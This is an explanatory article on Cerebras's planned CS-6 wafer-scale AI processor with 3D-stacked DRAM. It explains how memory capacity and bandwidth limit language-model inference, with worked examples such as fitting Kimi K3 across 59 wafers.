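# The Cerebras CS-6: a wafer-scale AI chip with stacked DRAM

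## How memory sets the speed and cost of running a language model

The CS-6 is a planned computer for running large AI models. Its designer, Cerebras Systems of Sunnyvale, California, makes each of its processors from a whole silicon wafer. Cerebras previewed the machine on 25 August 2026 at Hot Chips, a yearly conference on processor design. The company's current processors keep all their working memory on the wafer as SRAM, which is fast but takes up a lot of silicon. The CS-6, two generations away, is meant to add DRAM, a slower but much denser memory, stacked in layers with the wafer. Each machine could then hold more of a model, according to *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026), which Cerebras posted on the day of the preview.

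### Weights, tokens and the KV cache

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model runs. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each. Storing them less precisely, at four bits each, would reduce that to 35 GB, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

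Each request passes through two phases. In prefill, the machine processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, finishing each token before it starts the next. Operators often run the two phases on different servers, which engineers call disaggregated inference (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). Decode usually needs more of the hardware. When DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, deployed its V3 model, it gave decode ten times as many machines as prefill (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient LLM Inference*).

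A model would waste a great deal of work if it reprocessed the whole text for every new token. So for each token, every layer of the model computes a "key" and a "value", two lists of numbers through which later tokens can draw on that earlier one, and the machine stores them. This store is the KV cache. Prefill fills it, and each decode step reads it and adds one more entry. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size for one request, with two-byte numbers:

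KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2

The first 2 stands for the key and the value, and the last 2 stands for the two bytes. "Heads" are the parallel units that look back. The smaller Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, so its cache takes 131,072 bytes for every token of text. At about 4,000 tokens the cache is 537 megabytes, which is small next to the 16 GB of weights. At 128,000 tokens it is 17 GB, which is larger than the weights.

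All users share the model's weights, but each needs a separate cache. Davies and colleagues at Nvidia estimate that one user of Llama 3 405B with 64,000 tokens of context needs about 16 GB of cache. Thirty-two such users need 504 GB, or 881 GB including the weights. Model designers have worked hard to shrink the cache. In Llama, groups of attention heads share keys and values. DeepSeek compresses keys and values into a shorter list, which Patel and Singh say makes the cache roughly ten times smaller than in the original design. But contexts have also grown, so the memory saved tends to be used for longer texts.

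### The bandwidth bound

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is multiplication by weights. During prefill, the chip fetches a weight once and applies it to every token of the prompt. During decode for a single user, it does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight it fetches.

imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?*, an explainer from the Belgian chip research institute, puts numbers on the difference. Nvidia's B200 is a GPU, the kind of processor that runs most AI models, and it must do about 280 operations per byte fetched to keep its arithmetic units busy. Multiplying two square matrices of 4,096 rows, which resembles prefill, gives 1,365 operations per byte. Multiplying such a matrix by a single column of numbers, which is what decode does, gives one. The arithmetic units then spend almost all their time waiting for data.

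From this follows a floor on the time of a decode step, which Davies and colleagues write as:

time per step ≥ (bytes of weights + bytes of KV cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

Bandwidth here means the number of bytes per second the processor can read from memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-weight model. Reading its 140 GB of weights at 2 terabytes per second (TB/s) takes 70 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes half a millisecond. One user therefore gets at most 14 tokens per second, and doubling the processor's arithmetic speed would not raise that limit.

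Serving several users together, or batching, lets them share each read of the weights, but the machine must still read every user's cache separately. If ten people use this model at once, each with 4,000 tokens of context and so 1.3 GB of cache, every step reads 153 GB and takes 77 milliseconds. Each step yields ten tokens, so the machine produces about 130 tokens per second instead of 14, and each user's output slows only slightly. If each person has 128,000 tokens of context instead, the caches total 429 GB, a step takes 285 milliseconds, and total output falls to about 35 tokens per second.

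An operator who serves more users at once on a machine sells more tokens per hour, but each user waits longer for them. Customers do pay extra for speed. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a fast mode of its Claude Opus 4.6 model that promised 2.5 times the speed.

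The bound is a minimum time, and real machines can take much longer. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports timings of models with 7 to 8 billion weights, serving one user, on four Nvidia GPUs. The slowest, the L4, reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth. The H100 has eleven times the L4's bandwidth but reached only 27% of its peak, so it ran less than four times as fast. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. The bound still applies to each pass, but one reading of the weights can yield more than one token, so the time per token can fall below the bound.

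Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. Part of each layer is divided into many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion for any one token. DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion of roughly 700 billion, according to *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026). For a single user, this greatly reduces the amount of data read from memory per token. It does not reduce the storage needed, because the next token may go to any expert and all of them must stay in memory.

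A mixture-of-experts model also loses much of its saving in memory reads when it serves many users at once. If each token goes to 8 of 256 experts chosen at random (real routers are less even), one user's token uses 3% of the experts in a layer, while one token each from 64 users uses about 87%. A busy server reads nearly the whole model at every step, so it still needs memory that is both very large and very fast.

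### SRAM, DRAM and HBM

No single kind of memory is both, and the reason starts with the cell that holds one bit.

An SRAM cell typically has six transistors, wired so that they hold each other in one of two states while the power is on. The cell drives its output wire itself, which makes reading quick. It is made from the same kind of transistors as the processor, so designers can place it anywhere among the arithmetic circuits, but it takes up a lot of space.

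A DRAM cell has one transistor and one capacitor, which stores a tiny electric charge. It is far smaller and cheaper per bit than an SRAM cell. But the charge leaks, so the chip has to rewrite every row of cells, typically within 64 milliseconds. Reading is also slow, because the charge changes the voltage on a long shared wire only very slightly, and an amplifier must turn that change into a clear 0 or 1 and then restore the charge.

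Manufacturers make DRAM with a separate process tuned for capacitors, so it normally comes on its own chips, and data have to travel between those chips and the processor. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the delay in a GPU as about 20 clock cycles for SRAM beside the arithmetic units and about 400 for the main DRAM. For energy, Patel and Singh cite 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules to fetch 64 bits from off-chip DRAM, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on them. Those figures describe an older generation of chips, but the gap is so wide that its exact size hardly matters.

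High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is DRAM stacked beside the processor on a shared slab of silicon wiring. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* describes the current standard, HBM4, as a stack of up to 16 DRAM dies, no taller than 775 micrometres, with copper wires running straight down through the silicon. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data wires, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module on a circuit board. Each wire runs at about the same speed in both, so nearly all of HBM4's advantage, about 2,048 GB per second against 51, comes from having more wires. HBM is also expensive. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, found that its price per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, while that of standard DDR4 memory fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025.

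Memory capacity and bandwidth compete for the same space, because cells provide the capacity while wires and reading circuits provide the bandwidth. Bandwidth is highest when the memory consists of many small blocks, each close to the arithmetic circuits and with its own connection, but each connection takes up room that cells could use. There is also little room near the processor. HBM stacks have to line up along its edges, and Nvidia's newest GPUs have eight stacks.

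In the chips that Davies and colleagues modelled in 2025, higher memory bandwidth came with much less capacity. They assumed 192 GB at 18 TB/s for a processor with HBM4, 36 GB at 30 TB/s for one with DRAM stacked on it, and 0.5 GB at 117 TB/s for a processor of ordinary size that relied on SRAM alone. These figures are modelling assumptions, not product specifications, and a different DRAM stack could have a different balance of capacity and bandwidth.

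### The wafer-scale engine

Cerebras chose the SRAM end of that range and made the chip bigger. Chipmakers normally print many copies of a chip on a round silicon wafer and cut them apart. The printing equipment can expose at most 858 square millimetres at a time, which limits the size of an ordinary chip. Cerebras prints 84 identical fields in a 12-by-7 grid, leaves them uncut, and runs wires across the strips where the saw would normally cut. The result, the wafer-scale engine, is a square of silicon 21.5 centimetres on a side, or 46,225 square millimetres.

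Every wafer of that size has defects. Xie and colleagues describe how Cerebras makes the cores (the processors that do the work) tiny, so that a defect ruins very little. It prints about 970,000 cores, enables 900,000, and routes the wiring around the bad ones. Each core has its own SRAM next to it, and SRAM takes up about half of the wafer.

The current version, the WSE-3T, has 44 GB of SRAM and a memory bandwidth of 43.2 petabytes per second (43,200 TB/s), according to the press release in which Cerebras (2026) introduced the CS-4, a rack with three such wafers. Divided among the wafer's 900,000 cores, that is about 49 kilobytes and 48 GB per second each. A single core reads its memory about as fast as a processor reads one ordinary DDR5 module, so the wafer's high total bandwidth comes from all the cores reading at the same time.

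| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read all of it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DDR5 module (Ma and Patterson) | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 1.3 seconds |
| One HBM4 stack, largest in the standard (Ma and Patterson) | 64 GB | 2,048 GB/s | 31 milliseconds |
| One WSE-3T wafer (Cerebras) | 44 GB | 43,200,000 GB/s | 1 microsecond |

The last column gives the minimum time per token that bandwidth allows for a model that just fills the memory. For the wafer, this time is so short that other delays must limit the speed. Cerebras reports more than 4,400 tokens per second for each user on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. That is about 230 microseconds per token, during which a wafer could read its entire memory more than 200 times. Most of that time presumably goes into arithmetic and into moving intermediate results between cores and between wafers. The model of Davies and colleagues also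 suggests that other delays limit speed when bandwidth is high. In it, two to four times the bandwidth of 2025's HBM gave large gains in speed, but beyond that the gains shrank as coordination delays became the main limit.

ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) nevertheless calls bandwidth the number that matters most for inference. The CS-4 has double the bandwidth of its predecessor, the CS-3, and is up to twice as fast. But Cerebras doubled the bandwidth by doubling the clock speed, from about 1.4 to 2.8 gigahertz according to Gear Live's *Cerebras Built a Chip the Size of a Dinner Plate* (2026). This also doubled the speed of the arithmetic and the on-wafer network, so the comparison doesn't show which of the three changes made the CS-4 faster.

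The WSE-3T has a faster clock than the version before it but the same 44 GB of memory. A current GPU with eight HBM stacks holds 288 GB. Cerebras spread Llama 3 70B over four wafers, which together hold 176 GB. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 GB, which leaves 36 GB for all users' KV caches combined. A single request of 128,000 tokens would need 43 GB.

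## What Cerebras said about the CS-6

Cerebras discussed the CS-6 at the end of its Hot Chips talk, most of which was about the CS-4, launched the week before. In the post Cerebras published the same day, the CS-6 takes up a few short paragraphs and a closing line. Nearly everything outsiders know about the machine comes from that post and from reporters' accounts of the talk.

### The announcement

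A wafer-scale engine already covers as much of a wafer as is practical, so Cerebras reasons that a large increase in memory has to come from building upward. The company says it began this work in 2024. In the CS-6, it plans to connect the wafer's SRAM and cores to "3D-stacked DRAM through ultra-high-bandwidth connections". The DRAM is supposed to expand the machine's memory "dramatically" while keeping data close to the cores that use it. Cerebras calls this closeness locality and credits it for the speed of its current machines.

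With more memory, each system could hold more of a model, so running the model would take less equipment. Cerebras describes the result as ultrafast inference in an "order-of-magnitude smaller system footprint", or roughly a tenth of some current size. Cerebras gives no speed for the CS-6, although the same post gives targets in tokens per second for the CS-5, due in 2027.

Cerebras maintains that SRAM on wafers "already scales economically" to the largest models, and it doesn't present the DRAM as a cure for a weakness. SemiAnalysis's figures make that hard to accept. In *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) estimated that an operator would need about 20 wafers to run DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, at all with a context of one million tokens, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. They put the upfront cost at more than $20 million.

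The idea of adding DRAM was already public in May, when Xie and colleagues reported that Cerebras had shown a concept for attaching a whole wafer of DRAM to the wafer-scale engine by hybrid bonding. This method joins copper contacts on the two surfaces directly, without solder. They had doubts about the timeline and the feasibility. Bonding one wafer to another is an established process, but not for a wafer that has to work as a single chip. They expected problems with heat, mechanical stress and the bonding itself, but added that Cerebras had overcome similar problems before.

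Cerebras had also shown a second concept, a wafer of optical links that would move data off the engine faster. Its description of the CS-6 mentions the DRAM but not the optics, and does not say that the CS-6 uses the earlier DRAM concept. The machine could plausibly use a full DRAM wafer joined by hybrid bonding, but Cerebras has not announced that design.

### What Cerebras left out

The post's only technical figure for the CS-6 is the order of magnitude. The table lists the few hints Cerebras has given and what they don't specify.

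| Detail | What Cerebras has said | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The CS-6 follows the CS-5 | The year |
| DRAM capacity | Memory will expand "dramatically" | Gigabytes per wafer or per system |
| Bandwidth | The connections will be "ultra-high-bandwidth" | Bytes per second between the DRAM and the cores |
| Layers | The DRAM is "3D-stacked" | Whether one layer of DRAM sits on the wafer or several |
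| Bonding method | Nothing specific to the CS-6 | The type of bond, and whether the DRAM comes as whole wafers or separate dies |
| Memory supplier | Nothing | Who would make the DRAM, and whether to a custom design |
| Power | A general promise of better efficiency | Kilowatts per wafer or per system |
| Price | Ultrafast speeds will come "to everyone" | The price of a machine, or of the tokens it generates |

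The bandwidth is probably the most important of these. A manufacturer could use "ultra-high" for either the about 2 TB/s of one HBM4 stack or the about 43,200 TB/s of the SRAM on a WSE-3T. If the CS-6 has to read its weights from DRAM for every token, its speed will depend heavily on where in that range the new connections fall.

Cerebras also hasn't said which data would go into the DRAM. Its remark that "more of each model" could reside on each system suggests weights. But the machine could keep the most heavily used weights in SRAM and use the DRAM for rarely used experts or for the KV caches of users who are between requests. That arrangement would need much less DRAM bandwidth and would still be consistent with the announcement.

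It is also unclear how far the work has progressed. Cerebras says it started in 2024 but hasn't reported any progress since, such as bonding a test wafer.

Everything else is a prediction. In a notice at the end of the post, Cerebras classes all statements other than historical facts as "forward-looking", warns readers not to rely on them unduly, and accepts no obligation to update them. American companies routinely include such notices because securities law gives them some protection from lawsuits over predictions that come with suitable warnings. So the notice isn't evidence of any particular doubt about the CS-6.

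The notice lists mostly commercial risks, including the company's history of losses, its access to capital and its dependence on a few customers, OpenAI among them. The risk closest to the CS-6 is a general one about the company's ability to launch new products and add new capabilities. Cerebras doesn't mention bonding, heat or the supply of DRAM, although it says the list is incomplete and refers readers to its regulatory filings for more. Gear Live is blunter, calling everything on the roadmap after the CS-4 "a slide deck".

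The August post still appears to be Cerebras's fullest account of the CS-6. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, describes the company's call with analysts after it reported third-quarter results on 12 November. Andrew Feldman, the chief executive, discussed a new contract with Microsoft and said that long waits for GPUs gave Cerebras an opening to sell more hardware. Feldman also said the company was considering ways to raise money. Cerebras was still making a loss and had a $26 billion backlog of orders for hardware and cloud services. Developing the CS-6 presumably has to compete with filling those orders for money and engineers.

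### How reporters read the plan

Cerebras gave few details, so reporters came to different conclusions about what the DRAM is for, and in one case about whether it is DRAM. Gear Live noticed that Wccftech, a hardware news site, had described the CS-6 as adding SRAM through 3D integration. This contradicts Cerebras's description, in which the SRAM is the memory already on the wafer and the DRAM is what the company plans to add. The confusion is understandable, since Cerebras names both kinds in the same sentence.

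A rough calculation also suggests that one layer of stacked SRAM couldn't provide the tenfold increase in memory capacity that Cerebras promises. SRAM takes up about half of the present wafer and holds 44 GB, so a second wafer made entirely of SRAM at the same density would hold about 88 GB. The total would be about 132 GB, or three times the present capacity.

ServeTheHome, reporting live from the talk, thought the plan was mainly to make room for more processing. It understood that Cerebras would cut the amount of SRAM on each wafer, fill the space with compute hardware, and use DRAM to make up for the lost memory. Cerebras's post doesn't mention cutting SRAM, but the idea makes engineering sense because DRAM can supply capacity cheaply but can't easily match SRAM's bandwidth. Each core reads its own memory, so more cores mean more bandwidth. If Cerebras halved the SRAM of every core and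 used the space for more cores of the same kind, the wafer would have room by area for about a third more cores, for a total of 1.2 million, and its SRAM would shrink to about 29 GB. If each core could still read its memory at the same speed, the total SRAM bandwidth would rise by a third, to nearly 58,000 TB/s.

ServeTheHome also says that stacking would let Cerebras design smaller processors with about as much memory as its largest SRAM-only engines. This fits less well with Cerebras's stated aim of greatly expanding memory, since a smaller chip with similar memory would not do that.

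Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) also reports a smaller chip, citing Cerebras's claim that stacking will reduce the area the chip needs while preserving the company's lead in inference speed. The article suggests that Cerebras might therefore be able to make more wafer-scale engines, which would help while chipmakers are competing for wafers. A speaker or slide at the conference may have suggested a smaller chip to both outlets, or they may have taken "footprint" to mean the area of a piece of silicon, as chip designers often do.

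That meaning is hard to reconcile with the rest of the announcement. A tenth of the present engine would be about 4,600 square millimetres, which is five times the size of the largest ordinary chip but only a small part of a wafer. Cerebras says it will stack DRAM "at wafer-scale". Moving memory into the DRAM also couldn't save that much area. SRAM takes up about half the wafer, so removing all of it would only halve the chip. To get down to a tenth, Cerebras would also have to remove most of the cores.

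Making the engine 10% or 20% smaller wouldn't produce more engines either, because each one would still use up a whole round wafer. Cerebras would have to shrink the engine to about half its present size to fit two on a wafer. The CS-6 could ease a wafer shortage more simply if each model needed fewer engines, since the same supply could then serve more customers. That would save logic wafers, but Cerebras would also need a supply of DRAM.

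"Footprint" could also refer to a rack's floor space. ServeTheHome and Gear Live both report that Cerebras intends to reuse Nexus, the rack design introduced with the CS-4, for the CS-5 and CS-6. In its post, Cerebras confirms this for the CS-5 and says the design will support several generations, but it doesn't mention Nexus in connection with the CS-6. If the frame stays the same, each rack will take up as much floor as before, so an operator can save space only by using fewer racks.

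Cerebras seems to mean the total equipment needed to run a model. It refers to a "system footprint" just after explaining that fitting more of a model on each system reduces "the infrastructure required to run it". For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a tenfold reduction in the estimate by Xie and colleagues would leave two to four wafers.

Even so, the size of the promise depends on what Cerebras is comparing the CS-6 with, and it doesn't say. A CS-3 contains one wafer and a CS-4 contains three, so a model that needs 20 wafers occupies 20 CS-3 systems but seven CS-4 systems, although the memory on each wafer is the same. If the CS-6 also has three wafers, and its footprint is the number of systems a model needs, a tenfold reduction from the CS-3 would require about 3.3 times as much memory per wafer, while a tenfold reduction from the CS-4 would require ten times as much.

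## Why 44 GB of memory per wafer is a limit

Cerebras needs stacked DRAM because newer chipmaking processes no longer let it fit much more SRAM on a wafer. The first wafer-scale engine, the WSE-1, had 18 GB of SRAM and used a 16-nanometre process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Cerebras's wafers. The WSE-2 used a 7-nanometre process and had 40 GB, but the WSE-3 moved to 5 nanometres and had only 44 GB. Xie and colleagues point out that memory grew by 10% from the WSE-2 to the WSE-3, while the number of logic transistors grew by about 50%. The WSE-3T reuses the 5-nanometre design, so it gained no memory.

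Cerebras used most of the benefit of the move to 5 nanometres for arithmetic. The WSE-2 had 850,000 cores, according to Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*. The WSE-3 has 900,000, with nearly the same amount of memory per core. Lockwood's reference notes on the hardware attribute most of the WSE-3's extra speed to doubling the width of each core's arithmetic units.

### SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking

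The six transistors of an SRAM cell have to match closely for the cell to hold its bit reliably, and matching gets harder as transistors get smaller. Partly for this reason, SRAM has shrunk much more slowly than logic in recent processes. WikiChip Fuse's conference report *IEDM 2022* gives the area of TSMC's densest cell as 0.021 square micrometres at 5 nanometres. The first 3-nanometre process, N3B, made the cell 5% smaller, but the more relaxed N3E returned it to 0.021. For the same step from 5 to 3 nanometres, TSMC advertised 1.6 to 1.7 times as much logic in a given area, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm Node*.

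Sources disagree about whether SRAM shrinks on the 2-nanometre process, N2. Xie and colleagues wrote in May that it doesn't shrink there either, but Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives a cell size of 0.0175 square micrometres, which is 17% smaller. The Tom's Hardware figure is probably the better guide because it is specific. The last column of the table estimates how much SRAM a wafer could hold if Cerebras kept the present layout and shrank only the cells and their supporting circuits.

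| TSMC process | Densest SRAM cell (square micrometres) | SRAM per wafer in the same area |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nm (N5) | 0.021 | 44 GB |
| 3 nm, first version (N3B) | 0.0199 | 46 GB |
| 3 nm, relaxed version (N3E) | 0.021 | 44 GB |
| 2 nm (N2) | 0.0175 | 53 GB |

SRAM takes up about half of the wafer, or some 23,000 square millimetres, but the cells that hold the 44 GB cover much less. 44 GB is 352 billion bits, and at 0.021 square micrometres each they need about 7,400 square millimetres, or 16% of the silicon. Part of the difference comes from the circuits that select rows of cells and amplify their signals. Tom's Hardware gives a density of roughly 31.8 mebibits per square millimetre for this cell with such circuits included, and at that density 44 GB would need about 10,600 square millimetres. Much of the rest probably comes from dividing the memory into 900,000 small stores, each with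 its own circuits. Cerebras also prints 70,000 spare cores with their own SRAM, and it may use a larger, faster cell than TSMC's densest. Fewer, bigger blocks would presumably save space but reduce bandwidth.

Adding SRAM on the same process would take space from the cores. Gear Live reports that Cerebras made this argument at Hot Chips, saying that logic and memory already use the whole wafer. Increasing memory by 50%, to 66 GB, would expand SRAM from half the wafer to three quarters, leaving half as much space for everything else. The wafer could then hold half as many cores of the same kind, each with three times the memory. If each core still read at the same speed, the wafer's total memory bandwidth would fall by half.

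A newer process would help a little, because logic still shrinks. If Cerebras moved to 3 nanometres, kept the same cores and used all the freed space for SRAM, the wafer would hold about 61 GB. At 2 nanometres it might hold 75 GB, which is still less than double the present capacity. Both estimates are generous, because they assume that everything except the SRAM shrinks at TSMC's advertised rate and that Cerebras adds no arithmetic hardware.

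### Fitting Kimi K3 on 59 wafers

In *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026), Cerebras works through what 44 GB means for Kimi K3, a large open mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The example starts with 3 trillion weights at four bits each, which take up 1.5 TB. K3 has 93 layers, so each layer needs about 16 GB.

K3 has 24 full-attention layers and 69 linear-attention layers. In a full-attention layer, a token can attend to every earlier token, so the layer needs a KV cache that grows with the text. Chieng calls these layers "dense", but "full-attention" is clearer because "dense" can also mean a layer without experts. Each linear-attention layer keeps one fixed-size table of numbers per request and updates it with every new token.

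Two linear-attention layers fit on a wafer and take up 32 GB. Chieng puts only one full-attention layer on a wafer and leaves the remaining 28 GB for the KV cache. The linear-attention layers therefore need 35 wafers and the full-attention layers 24, or 59 in total. These fill 20 CS-4 racks, which hold up to three wafers each. Xie and colleagues estimated in May that the parts for a CS-3 and its memory server cost about $450,000, and in August they expected a similar cost per wafer for the CS-4. At that price, the parts for 59 wafers would cost about $27 million.

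The 16 GB figure is rounded, but a more exact count gives the same number of wafers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's official description, gives 2.8 trillion weights instead of 3 trillion, which alone would make the model smaller. However, the four-bit format also stores a shared scale factor for every 32 weights, and Moonshot left some parts of the model, including the attention weights, at higher precision. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a page of specifications and benchmarks, lists these parts. Counting them at two bytes per weight brings the total to nearly 1.6 TB, or about 17 GB per layer.

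The weights alone would fit on 35 completely full wafers. Some space is lost because a third layer doesn't fit into the 12 GB left beside two others. K3 also has a full-attention layer after every three linear ones. Reaching 59 wafers requires putting some linear layers from either side of a full-attention layer on the same wafer, so a token leaves that wafer and later returns to it. Keeping the layers strictly in order would take 70 wafers. Chieng explains that in practice Cerebras divides models into stages much smaller than a layer, so a real deployment may use a different number.

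Nearly all of this memory holds experts. Every layer except the first has 896 of them, and K3's published dimensions imply that each expert has about 33 million weights. Together, the experts make up 97% of the model. A token uses only 16 experts in each of these layers, so the cores read less than 2% of the layer's expert weights to process it, while the rest take up equally expensive SRAM.

The size of a single layer also matters. Xie and colleagues argue that the connections between wafers are too slow for Cerebras to spread one layer's experts over several wafers, because each token would have to travel to the other wafers and back at every layer. That leaves the pipeline, which keeps each layer whole on one wafer. K3's layers fit easily, but if a model that also had 93 layers grew beyond about 8 trillion weights, each layer would exceed 44 GB even without a KV cache. Cerebras would then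 have to split layers across wafers, unless the model's designers used more, smaller layers.

### How many requests fit

The 28 GB beside each full-attention layer limits how many requests K3 can serve at once. The number of tokens that fit in it depends on how much the model stores for each one.

K3 compresses its keys and values by the method that DeepSeek introduced. According to SemiAnalysis, each full-attention layer reduces them to a list of 512 numbers, with 64 more alongside it, which makes 576 numbers per token. Chieng assumes one byte for each number and an average request of 256,000 tokens. Taking 256k as 262,144 tokens, as programmers usually do, one request needs 151 megabytes in each layer:

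requests that fit = 28 GB ÷ (262,144 tokens × 576 bytes) ≈ 185

This is the limit for all 59 wafers together. Every request passes through every layer, so it needs a cache on each of the 24 full-attention wafers. A request's caches take up 3.6 GB in total, and the 24 wafers fill up at the same time.

| Tokens per request | Cache in each full-attention layer | Requests that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 (64k) | 38 MB | 741 |
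| 96,300 | 55 MB | 504 |
| 262,144 (256k) | 151 MB | 185 |
| 1,048,576 (K3's maximum) | 604 MB | 46 |

Xie and colleagues reported in May that Cerebras planned its service around an average of 64,000 tokens. They considered this too low because they found a median of 96,300 tokens in about 432,000 requests collected from coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. Coding agents probably have longer contexts than most other uses, but their users are also the customers Cerebras most wants.

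The linear-attention layers add little to these figures. Each layer's table has about 1.6 million numbers per request, or 6.3 megabytes at four bytes per number. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, compares the table's size to that of the cache for a few thousand tokens. For 185 requests, two such layers need 2.3 GB, which fits into the 12 GB left on their wafer.

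K3's design already saves a lot of memory. Without compression, its 96 heads would need 24,576 bytes per token in each full-attention layer, and only four requests of 256k tokens would fit. If all 93 layers used full attention, Chieng's method would require 93 wafers. Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, it keeps the 69 linear layers and changes the other 24 to sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. Each step then reads less of the cache, but the whole cache must still be stored because a later token may select any part of it.

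The limit also affects how well Cerebras can use the wafers. A pipeline needs at least one request per stage to keep every stage busy. If each of the 93 layers is a stage, 185 requests are enough for about two per stage. At K3's maximum context, only 46 requests fit, fewer than the number of wafers, so some wafers would always be idle.

GPUs have far more memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs has just enough to hold K3, according to vLLM. A full GB300 rack, with 72 GPUs, has about 20 TB of HBM. After loading the weights, it would have space for the caches of about 5,100 requests of 256k tokens each. That is an upper limit, since some ways of dividing a model among GPUs store the same cache several times. But GPUs are much slower for each user. On 16 GPUs of this type, vLLM measured 118 tokens per second for a single user, or 370 with speculative decoding. Chieng gives a range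 of 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens per second for models of several trillion weights on the WSE-3T.

### Why memory outside the wafer is too slow for decode

Cerebras could attach terabytes of ordinary DRAM to each wafer through a network, but data would reach the wafer slowly. A WSE-3T's external connections carry a total of 2.4 terabits per second, or 300 GB per second. That is double the CS-3's total, but about a seventh of the bandwidth of one HBM4 stack.

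Xie and colleagues attribute this weakness to the way Cerebras prints the wafer. All 84 fields must be identical so that the wires line up between fields. Fast external connections need special circuits, which take up 1 to 3 square millimetres each and are useful only near the wafer's edge. If Cerebras added such a circuit to the fields at the edge, it would also have to add it to the other 50, where it would waste space and obstruct the network that connects the cores.

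At 300 GB per second, loading one 16 GB layer takes about 53 milliseconds. For a user to receive 1,000 tokens per second, each token has to pass through all 93 layers in one millisecond. Loading the layers in turn onto a single wafer would take about five seconds per token.

A more careful design could keep only the experts off the wafer and fetch the 16 that each token uses. At four bits per weight, these take up 264 megabytes per layer, which the link can deliver in 0.9 milliseconds. Over 92 layers this adds up to about 81 milliseconds per token, so a user would get 12 tokens per second. Adding wafers with their own links would not speed this up much for a single user, because the model chooses a layer's experts only when the token reaches that layer. Software could try to predict the choice, but it would have to be right nearly all the time, and even correct predictions would use the same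 bandwidth.

Moving the KV cache off the wafer doesn't work much better. For a 256k-token request, each wafer holding a full-attention layer would have to read 151 megabytes through its link for every new token, which takes half a millisecond. The 24 full-attention layers together take 12 milliseconds, so a single user would get about 80 tokens per second. If 185 users shared the links, each would get about 11 tokens per second.

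The link is still fast enough to move a cache once. Each CS-3 comes with a server with 6 TB of ordinary DRAM, where Cerebras can keep the caches of users who are between requests. When a user returns, 24 wafers can load their parts of a 256k-token cache in parallel. On a CS-4, this takes about half a millisecond if the server can supply the data that fast. The same kind of transfer makes it possible to run prefill on GPUs. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) describes a joint design of this kind, which the two companies announced on 1 December. The cache still has to fit on the wafers during decode.

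Cerebras did keep weights in outside memory in its earlier training systems. Lockwood describes MemoryX, a group of servers with up to 1,200 TB of DRAM and flash storage, and a second group called SwarmX that passed data between MemoryX and the wafers. This arrangement suits training because a wafer can apply each layer to very many tokens before it needs the next layer. If 100,000 tokens share a transfer of 53 milliseconds, the transfer adds about half a microsecond per token. In decode, even 185 requests would share the transfer among far fewer tokens.

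### Cerebras's case for SRAM

Cerebras's claim that SRAM scales economically depends largely on the pipeline, which lets the 59 wafers work on different requests at the same time. While one stage handles a token for request A, the stage before it handles request B, and the one before that handles request C. Chieng says it is a common misconception that 58 wafers must wait while one works on a token. Each stage can also batch a small group of requests. The weights stay in place, and only activations, the small intermediate results for each token, pass between wafers.

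Chieng gives about 2 microseconds for each crossing between wafers. In K3's layer order, a token changes wafers about 70 times, which adds about 140 microseconds. That is a noticeable but not prohibitive part of the millisecond available for each token at 1,000 tokens per second.

The best evidence that this works comes from an earlier model, Kimi K2.6, which has one trillion weights. On 6 May 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured it at 981 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware (Cerebras, 2026), 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest service, which ran on GPUs. Cerebras used the model's original four-bit weights and speculative decoding. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that the model ran on about 20 CS-3 systems, with all the experts of a layer on the same wafer.

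So a very large model can still run fast when it is divided among 20 wafers. This result is more convincing because the CS-3 had slower links than the CS-4, with a network delay of about 5 microseconds. The evidence for still larger models is weaker. In its CS-4 announcement, Cerebras (2026) claims more than 1,000 tokens per second on models above 10 trillion weights, but describes this as an extrapolation from internal tests.

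The K2.6 result provides little evidence about cost, because Artificial Analysis used a private connection and Cerebras didn't report how many other requests the machines were handling. A pipeline can be very fast for one user while most of its stages are empty.

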